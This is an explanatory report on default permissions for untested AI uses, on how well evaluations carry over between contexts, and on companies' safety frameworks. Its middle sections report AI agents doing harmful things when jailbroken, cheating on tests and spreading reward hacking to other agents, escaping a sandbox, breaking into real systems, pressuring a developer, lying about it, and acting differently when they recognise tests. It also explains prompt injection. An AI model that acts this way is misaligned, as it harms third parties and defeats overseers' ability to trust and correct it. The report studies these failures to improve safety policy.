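# Default permissions for AI uses that no evaluation has covered

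## What is an untested use, and what does a default decide?

AI companies test their models before release, but the tests cover only some of the ways people later use the models. An untested use is one the tests did not cover. A default permission is the rule that applies to an untested use until someone makes a specific decision about it. The rule either allows the use until someone forbids it or forbids the use until someone approves it. AI companies face this choice when they write safety policies, as do legislators when they write AI law. Regulators of medicines and medical devices have faced versions of it for decades.

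Suppose a company tests a model as a chatbot that answers typed questions with text. The tests go well, and the company releases the chatbot. Some months later, it gives the same model a web browser, then access to the user's email account, then a payment card. With each addition, the old tests become less relevant to what the model is doing, even though the model has not changed.

### Models, systems and evaluations

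In everyday speech, "the AI" can mean either a model or the system built around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for definitions, and found that the regulatory and technical documents often leave the boundary between the two unclear. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that joins these to any other components. The system therefore includes the standing instructions that an operator writes for a chatbot, a database that the chatbot searches, and a browser that it uses. A model can output the text of a command, but other software has to turn the command into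 a click or a payment, so Sun and colleagues attribute the capacity to act to the system.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it can settle who is at fault. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers and not the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the output.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or likely impact, before or after deployment. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs attack the system to look for weaknesses. A company can run either kind on the bare model or on the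 finished chatbot, and the results are evidence about different things. Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED*, a proposed method for getting from test results to deployment decisions, that the decision always concerns the system. A model with good benchmark scores may still be deployed with a tool that moves money and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality.

### What a clearance covers

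A clearance is a decision by a company or regulator to let people use a model or product, subject to any limits the decision sets. The evidence for it comes from particular settings. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give a medical example in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Good results on photographs of the retina support using software to detect a diabetic eye disease in such photographs. They do not yet show that the software can guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic, where the patients and image quality may differ and the photographs may lack clinical context. Mukundan and colleagues argue that regulators should permit reliance only within the scope that the evidence supports.

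For the chatbot, then, clearance means that the company ran certain tests on a certain configuration and found nothing bad enough to hold it back, not that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that even in the tested setting, a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, since bugs often escape testers, especially those with limited access or resources. The clearance also provides no evidence for or against letting the chatbot use a payment card.

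Srivastava proposes writing these limits into the record. Each authorisation would name the responsible authority, its conditions and how long it lasts. Each piece of evidence would carry an expiry date and the exact configuration that produced it, so a change to the system would cancel only the evidence that depended on the changed part. The scheme is sensible in principle, but Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

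### The parts of a deployment context

A deployment context is the setting in which people use a model: its users, tools, degree of autonomy, length of task, stakes, scale and safeguards. A context is untested if no evaluation used in the release decision represents it. Engineers of automated cars use a similar concept, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a vehicle is designed to work in, such as dry motorways in daylight. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending this concept to all AI, and argued that without such a boundary, a general model has so many applications that its risk is impossible to assess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar approach to agentic systems, which take actions through software over several steps. It ties release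 criteria to the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the domain and the scope of what the system can do.

A change in any single part can take a use outside what the company tested, even if everything else stays fixed.

Users differ in age, skill and language. Bengio and colleagues report that people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language uncommon in its training data, so tests in English may not represent use in that language. Tools turn text into actions and also bring in text the user didn't write. Autonomy is how much a system does before a person checks it, and an approval button adds little oversight if the user presses it without reading.

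Simple arithmetic shows the effect of task length and scale. Suppose a system gets each step right 99 times in 100 and its errors are independent. It will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Or suppose a serious failure occurs once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a service with ten million conversations a day will have about ten such failures daily.

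Stakes are the consequences of an error. A wrong figure for a drug dose matters far more on a hospital ward than in a pub quiz. Safeguards are measures that keep an error from causing harm, such as content filters, spending caps and monitoring. Their effectiveness also depends on the rest of the context. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the possibility that a safeguard has never been tried with the permissions and components of the deployed system.

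Srivastava's formula for the expected loss from a technical failure helps to show how these parts interact. For one use of a given system,

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm.

In an invented example, the chatbot fails once in 1,000 uses, one failure in 100 does any harm, and the average harm costs $10, so the expected loss is a hundredth of a cent per use. If the chatbot is then given the payment card and fails just as often, but half of all failures go through as purchases with an average loss of $200, the expected loss rises to 10 cents per use, a thousand times as much. A test that measured only the failure rate would not detect this increase. In practice the failure rate would probably change too, since paying for things is a different task from answering questions.

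In the chatbot example each new tool alters several parts of the context at once:

| Part of the context | Browser added | Email added | Payment card added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Authors of web pages can now feed text to the model | Anyone who writes to the user can do so too | Little change, though sellers gain a reason to try |
| Tools | Reads pages, clicks, fills in forms | Reads the mailbox, sends messages | Spends money |
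| Autonomy | Many clicks per instruction | May send without approval | May buy without approval |
| Task length | From one reply to dozens of steps | Threads that run for days | Orders, deliveries and refunds over weeks |
| Stakes | A wrong form, a bad download | Leaked private data, messages nobody can recall | Direct financial loss |
| Scale | Many page visits per request | One instruction can reach hundreds of people | Repeated or duplicate purchases |
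| Safeguards | A filter on chat replies does not check clicks | Needs limits on recipients and content | Needs a spending cap and a way to reverse payments |

The table understates the problem because a system can use several tools together. An attacker can hide instructions to the model in a web page, which is called prompt injection. If the system has only a browser, it has access to little of the user's private information. If it also has access to the user's mailbox, the same page might get it to forward private emails. A company could test the system with each tool separately, find no problems, and still have no evidence about how it behaves with both.

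### Untested, dangerous and misused

An untested use is one whose risk nobody has measured. It may turn out to be harmless. If the company tests the browser and finds that the system types passwords into fake login pages, the use is known to be dangerous. The company can then ban it based on that finding, without relying on a default.

Misuse depends on intent, not on whether a use has been tested. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm on purpose, and a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. A fraudster who has the original chatbot write scam letters is misusing it, though the company may have tested that context thoroughly. A pensioner who lets the new version order groceries is not misusing it, even though the context is untested. Misuse can also occur in an untested context, as when a stranger's web page hijacks the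 pensioner's shopping. Srivastava treats failure, misuse and harm from a system that works as intended separately, because each requires its own evidence, and adds a rule that an unresolved question never counts as a sign of safety. There is some reason for that caution with agents because, according to *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), their ability to carry out tasks often extends to unfamiliar ones when their ability to do them safely does not.

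### Default-deny, default-permit and conditional permission

Default-deny forbids a use until someone has cleared it, so the payment card stays off until the company has tested it. Default-permit allows a use until someone has specifically forbidden it, so every user gets the card at once, and the company withdraws it if purchases go wrong. Conditional permission falls between the two and lets an untested use begin only within set limits, such as a small number of users, monitoring and a stop condition. The company might give the card to 500 users with a $50 cap and a person watching the transactions.

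The classic statement of denying by default comes from a 1975 tutorial on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. One of its eight design principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, gave two reasons for it. First, the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects in it, and refusing access to those is safer. Second, mistakes are easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to lock out someone entitled to get in, who soon complains, while an error in a rule that excludes people tends to let in someone it should have stopped, which normal use may never reveal.

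Both reasons carry over to AI reasonably well. But the argument is about which mistakes people notice, and it leaves out the value of the useful things that a refusal prevents. That loss is usually small for a locked file, since the owner can grant access in a moment, but clearing a new use of an AI model may take months of testing.

Software that governs AI agents now applies the principle directly. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lays out a design for businesses in which a program compares each request with a list of policies and denies it if none matches. A request to summarise an employee's contract might match three policies: one that allows requests to language models, one that requires a scan for personal data and secrets, and one that requires an audit record. The program then allows the request, subject to the scan and the record. The example also shows a weakness of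 any default, since it governs only the cases no other rule covers. If a policy allows all requests to language models, the default applies to very few requests. A company that clears its chatbot for "general assistance" has arguably cleared the payment card as well, whatever its official default.

In debates about AI and hacking, "deny by default" can also mean restricting who gets access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) reserves this approach for the most dangerous cyber capabilities and would let selected defenders use them after checks on their identity and security. The restriction could apply even to a capability that has been thoroughly tested.

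### The rule, the burden of proof and the power to enforce

People who argue about defaults often run together what the rule is, who has to prove something, and who can make the rule stick.

Default-deny usually comes with a burden on the company to show that a use is safe, but it doesn't have to. A default-deny law could put the burden on the regulator by forbidding AI payment agents until the regulator clears them, but requiring it to clear any application within 60 days unless it can demonstrate a danger. A default-permit law could also put the burden on the company by allowing the agents from the first day, but requiring the company to produce evidence of safety whenever the regulator asks and banning the agents if the evidence is poor.

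Enforcement depends on who controls the system. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off a payment tool for everyone. If it has published the model's parameters for download, it can do little more than forbid the same use in the licence. Tools are also easier to control than topics. Software can block every call to a payment service, but questions about drug doses and recipes arrive through the same text box, and a filter may misclassify either one. If nobody can enforce a default-deny rule, people willing to break it can use the system as if the default were to permit.

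### Why general-purpose models make the problem acute

The problem was smaller with older, task-specific AI, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A developer who builds a system to predict loan defaults knows the task, so evaluators know what to measure. They can bound the inputs and uses that the test must cover, and other evaluators can repeat it. A general-purpose language model learns to predict missing words, and its other abilities come from that training. The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The stories may contain unsuitable material, the legal drafts may invent facts or leak client secrets, and the code may have security holes. Developers often cannot foresee the final uses. Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should mostly target applications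 and their consequences, and turn to technical properties of the model only as a last resort.

A medicine comes to market with a list of approved uses. Doctors may often prescribe it for other uses, known as off-label use, but the limits of the approval are clear. EU law sets a similar boundary by a product's intended purpose, the use that its provider specifies. General-purpose models usually come with a list of prohibited uses instead. Bengio and colleagues note that developers commonly publish acceptable-use and prohibited-use policies with new models. So a use that no list mentions is unapproved for a drug but permitted for a model.

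Longer lists of approved uses would help, but many uses would still be missing from them. If each of the seven parts of a deployment context had just three possible settings, a single model would have 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations, without counting differences in task. A company that tested a hundred of them would leave more than 2,000 to the default.

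## How much does a test in one context tell us about another?

The 2,000 or so untested combinations would matter less if results from the tested hundred also held for them. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which a finding carries over from the setting of a study to the setting where people rely on it. Mukundan and colleagues write that the two settings may differ in people, circumstances, period and workflow. They distinguish external validity from construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers wanted to measure. Tests of AI agents have had problems with both.

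Suppose people use a system in several kinds of situation, where situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all use and produces failures at a rate rᵢ. The overall failure rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

If a company tested every kind of situation but in the wrong proportions, it can correct its estimate by reweighting the results to match actual use. It can't do this if it never tested one kind, because the failure rate for that kind could be anything. Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations, and shopping makes up a fifth of its use after it gets the payment card. R stays at 0.1% if the chatbot fails just as rarely at shopping, but rises to about 1.1% if it fails at shopping 5% of the time. The tests from before it had the card are equally consistent with both possibilities.

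In other fields, engineers can often use theory to predict results in conditions they haven't tested. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of car crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because physics explains how speed affects the result. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Stanovsky and colleagues tested 11 open models on 160 harmful requests, each written in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capital letters and punctuation. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. These models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones, and without a theory the only way to find out is to test them.

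### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2024 researchers began to check whether these models still refuse when given tools. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 110 harmful tasks, such as fraud and harassment, that required several steps with simulated tools. When no one tried to bypass their safety training, Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85%.

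*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) tested 100 harmful requests on models as chatbots and on the same models controlling a web browser. Models that refused in conversation often went ahead in the browser. After people reworded the requests, a browser agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one running o1-preview attempted 63.

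Those models are several generations old, but newer ones show signs of the same gap. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, new evaluations found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts toward chemical weapons. This is weaker evidence than a matched comparison with figures for both contexts.

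Larger tests of agents do not measure the gap. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which people tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful agent behaviour. Of their 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The contest did not also test the models as chatbots, so its results cannot separate the effect of the tools from weaknesses the models already had.

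A good result on one agent test does not guarantee a good result on another. Anthropic found models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. It later reported substantial progress on blackmail, which it knew how to test for, but its follow-up work described cases of agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human stand-in.

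### Passing by cheating

An agent with tools can also pass a test without doing the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. This is a failure of construct validity. For example, a tester may conclude that a model can break into a certain kind of system when the model has only found a flaw in the test.

Cheating rates measured in one set of tests can be far too low for another. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Two earlier audits had put cheating at 0.3% of test logs and 3.4% of successful ones. Those audits covered other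 models and records, and applying their figures to these tests would have underestimated cheating by a factor of ten or more.

The instructions also affected the cheating rate. Forbidding cheating, listing the banned methods and threatening automatic failure cut it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but raised it for four models. If a company tests an agent under one set of standing instructions and sells it to businesses that write their own, the new instructions could change how often it cheats, and the company can't be sure in which direction.

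The context also includes other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. Of those that saw a cheat accepted by the check, 94% cheated themselves. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

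Agents also kept cheating after they could no longer see a teammate's cheat. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid controlled what the agents saw, so these differences have a clear cause, which is rare in this field. They also mean that a company could test an agent alone, find almost no cheating, and then sell it for use in teams where most of the agents cheat. Something similar has happened outside a controlled study. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged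 more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive its automatic scorer. Agents in the same benchmark also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Longer tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a case where the main change was the length of the task. OpenAI had developed a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods, and had used it to disprove a conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff then used the model under monitoring and saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI suspended access.

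In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. After trying for about an hour, it got out of a sandbox that should have kept it off the internet. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

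Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of barrier. The sandbox's good record therefore depended partly on those models, and it stopped being good evidence once a more persistent model arrived. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem and continued after a security check blocked it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something nobody would have approved. Tests and controls that examine one action at a time will miss this.

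OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. The earlier calculation about task length assumed a constant error rate per step. If a model gradually forgets what the user told it not to do, the error rate rises as the task goes on, and a forecast from short tests will be too optimistic.

OpenAI used the incidents to write new evaluations, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the report. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI changed the training, evaluations and monitoring together, so nobody can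 tell how much the better evaluations contributed.

### Tests that reached real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company counted three incidents, involving six runs out of 141,006, according to a quotation on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Axios reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

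Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes how the test setting differed from the intended one. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The testers had also removed the safeguards against hacking that released models have, to measure the models' full ability. Actions that are the purpose of the exercise in a sealed environment are a break-in when the target is a real organisation's server.

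Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a batch of records its first scan had missed, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. It then broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information. Anthropic found that the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in 1%.

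A separate case counts against blaming all this on a badly configured test. UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, again without the usual safeguards, and no tester misled the model about its connection. On August 4, UK AISI reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. Semafor reports that the model wrote malicious code, set up fake accounts to press a human developer into accepting the code, and then told people that it had made an innocent mistake.

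Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to two tendencies in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away signs that a network is real and keeps treating it as a simulation. The other is recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the test reports it publishes with its models, so its tests had revealed the relevant faults but not these consequences. In terms of Srivastava's formula for expected loss, the company knew something about the probability of failure, but the live connection changed the probability that a failure would do harm.

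The incidents are a poor guide to ordinary use because the conditions differ, which is also why ordinary tests didn't predict the incidents well. When someone asks a released Claude model to plan a holiday, the safeguards are on and the person isn't asking it to attack anything. The figure of six runs in 141,006 should not be used as evidence that ordinary use is either safe or unsafe.

Monitoring also covered one context better than another. Anthropic had systems that reviewed its staff's use of coding agents, but for most evaluations it only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. It says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. The company has since changed its rules for such tests.

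### Predicting behaviour by replaying real use

The best evidence that test results can carry over to another context comes from tests that copy real use as closely as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

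One advantage of replaying real conversations is that the new model has little reason to treat them as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked whether records came from tests or real use, classified at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, traditional results will be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use, even if the tasks are realistic.

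The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the predicted and true rates by the smaller. The median error was 1.5, which is the error of a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. Among kinds of banned content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct 54% of the time.

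The researchers had also predicted that the method would beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Overall, it did not. For GPT-5.4, the method was closer in 11 of 20 categories, little better than chance. Many rates had hardly moved between the two models, and assuming no change is hard to beat in those cases. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the method was closer in 8 of them. Companies most need a forecast when rates change this much, but 11 categories is a small sample.

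Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast, which was their worst error. To find out why their forecasts were wrong, they separated errors caused by differences in what users typed from errors caused by differences between the simulated and the real software environment. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

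An experiment with older conversations also suggests that changes in what people type increase the error moderately. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with much earlier OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is a respectable result for conversations that were two years out of date and came from a different group of users.

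Tools are harder to simulate because their responses depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by agents working for OpenAI staff. At first, when a judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator got access to the original run, the code files, past tool responses and read-only connections. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in simulated runs were also close to its real rates. These results are good evidence that the simulations were realistic, though forecasting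 the behaviour of a new model with new tools would be a harder test.

Businesses that build their own agents face the same difficulty with less data. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, runs simulated conversations with its customer-service agents before release. The simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But any tool that would change something in the bank's systems returns an invented response, so the simulation doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects. For the chatbot with the payment card, this kind of simulation would not test whether a payment that appeared to fail had gone through.

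Deployment simulation replays past use, so it can predict how a new model will behave in an old context. An untested use usually presents the reverse problem, an existing model in a new context. If no user has had a payment tool, for example, there are no conversations with it to replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. Their ChatGPT data also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so even a very large sample of real use covered only some contexts.

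### One model's record and another's

If a company hasn't tested a model for some use, the record of the previous model in the same product, such as a year of handling payments safely, may help predict how the new one will behave. OpenAI's study gives this some support, since forecasting no change between successive models did well. But assuming that one model will behave like another fails badly across developers, and sometimes across models from the same developer.

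Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, almost eighty times as often on the same scenarios. Small differences in rank mean little because the estimates are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large for chance to explain.

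Models from the same developer also differed. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. A company that replaced one of these models with the other from the same developer, and relied on the old test results, could misjudge the cheating rate by a factor of two or three even if nothing else changed.

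Some evidence suggests that models that behave well on one test also behave well on another. The tracker's front page shows three of the newest models with results for both cheating and resistance to requests about chemical and biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on all of these, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and then Gemini 4 Neon. Three models is a very small sample, and the order does not hold for every hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection. Prompt injection is the hazard that matters most when a chatbot gets a browser, and a buyer who chose a model by its cheating score would have learned little about how well it resists such attacks.

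### What developers publish about their agents

Outsiders can judge whether a test result applies in another context only if they know what the developer tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public information about 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, developers had published no internal safety test results. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) for the agent itself. Some developers may run private tests. But most of the agents run on models from a few large companies, so customers can usually read only a report on the model and have to guess how it will behave with the agent's tools and permissions.

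### Which changes break predictions most often

Much of this evidence comes from incident reports, and companies have no reason to write one about a new tool that caused no trouble. The reports are therefore weak evidence of how often a change of context causes harm, but they are more useful for comparing the changes with one another.

Test results have most often failed to predict a system's behavior when it was given access to things outside the conversation. Such access played a part in the browser study of 2024, in OpenAI's case of the public post and in all of the Claude incidents. Longer tasks come next, based mainly on OpenAI's persistent model. The effect of other agents being present has the best experimental support, though mostly for cheating. Removing safeguards probably made the Claude incidents worse, but the testers removed them in the same runs that had live internet access,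 so the separate effect is unknown.

Changes in who uses a chatbot, and what they ask it, have usually had less effect on how well earlier test results apply. The company in the example could probably open its text-only chatbot to another group of adults who write in the same language and expect its old results to be roughly right for common failures. It has much less reason to rely on those results when it adds the payment card, which both gives the model access to the outside world and lengthens its tasks.

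## What do AI companies' safety frameworks say about uses they did not test?

When a company adds a payment card to a chatbot it has already tested, someone has to decide whether the earlier clearance still applies. At the largest developers, any rule for this should be in the safety framework, the company's published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies typically name capabilities that would pose a severe risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. They promise stronger protections for a model that reaches a threshold, and promise to hold back deployment until those protections are ready.

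All of this concerns what the model can do. The implications for a new deployment context depend on what each company assesses, which events trigger a re-evaluation, and what people may do with the model between evaluations.

### Anthropic's policy in 2025 and 2026

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had protections that kept the risk acceptable. It assessed whether a model was close to thresholds in two areas, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research.

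Anthropic required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this standard if it had improved on automated tests in risky subjects by the equivalent of four times the effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware), or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic wrote that "no further testing is necessary" for a model below that standard.

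Neither trigger depended on who used the model, what tools it had or what was at stake. Giving an assessed model a browser would not have led to a new assessment unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, had ordered one. The six-month rule gave some protection by accident, because people keep finding better tools and prompts for old models, so a test from January may understate what the same model can do in July.

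Anthropic's 2025 policy had a default-deny rule for uncertainty about a model's capabilities. If Anthropic could not show, after a full assessment, that the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, it had to act as though the model had crossed one. The policy had no such rule for uncertainty about the setting in which people would use the model.

Anthropic has since replaced most of this. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

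The main requirement is now that Anthropic produce a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities and behaviour, its protections, the remaining risk, and whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on any deployment plans that follow from it. Anthropic must also produce an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and another within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

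A new product built on an old model meets neither condition, so it isn't covered until the next regular report. Reports may be published six months apart, and each may describe the situation up to 30 days before its publication. A use that began just after one report's cut-off date might therefore first be reported about seven months later, and people could use the product throughout that time.

Anthropic's 2026 policy gives context a new role. It refers to a "capability or usage threshold", and one of its thresholds depends on both capability and usage. That threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. The concern is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The same model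 could be well below this threshold when it suggests recipes and above it when it edits the code for training its successor.

Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, and perhaps later in governments. Models inside AI companies could interfere with the training of later models or with the evidence about their own safety. If Anthropic deploys an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, the next Risk Report has to cover it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, which might identify an unusually sensitive customer.

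Anthropic's response when a system crosses this usage threshold is less impressive. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the system will not commit such sabotage, probably supported by restricted access, code review and monitoring. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. It firmly plans to describe the systems, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. So the one threshold that takes proper account of context leads to disclosure, and a risky new use can continue while Anthropic prepares it.

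### OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, comes closer to a rule about untested contexts. It covers three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of these areas generally needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

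OpenAI lists the deployments it will test under the framework. The list includes new frontier models and agents that substantially extend what AI can do, as well as "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI's examples of such changes are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. The tests come before deployment, so the rule amounts to default-deny where it applies.

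The whole list applies only to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. The chatbot's new version would probably fall outside the rule, even though a payment card looks like a significant new feature, because buying groceries brings the model no closer to making a pathogen. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides doubtful cases.

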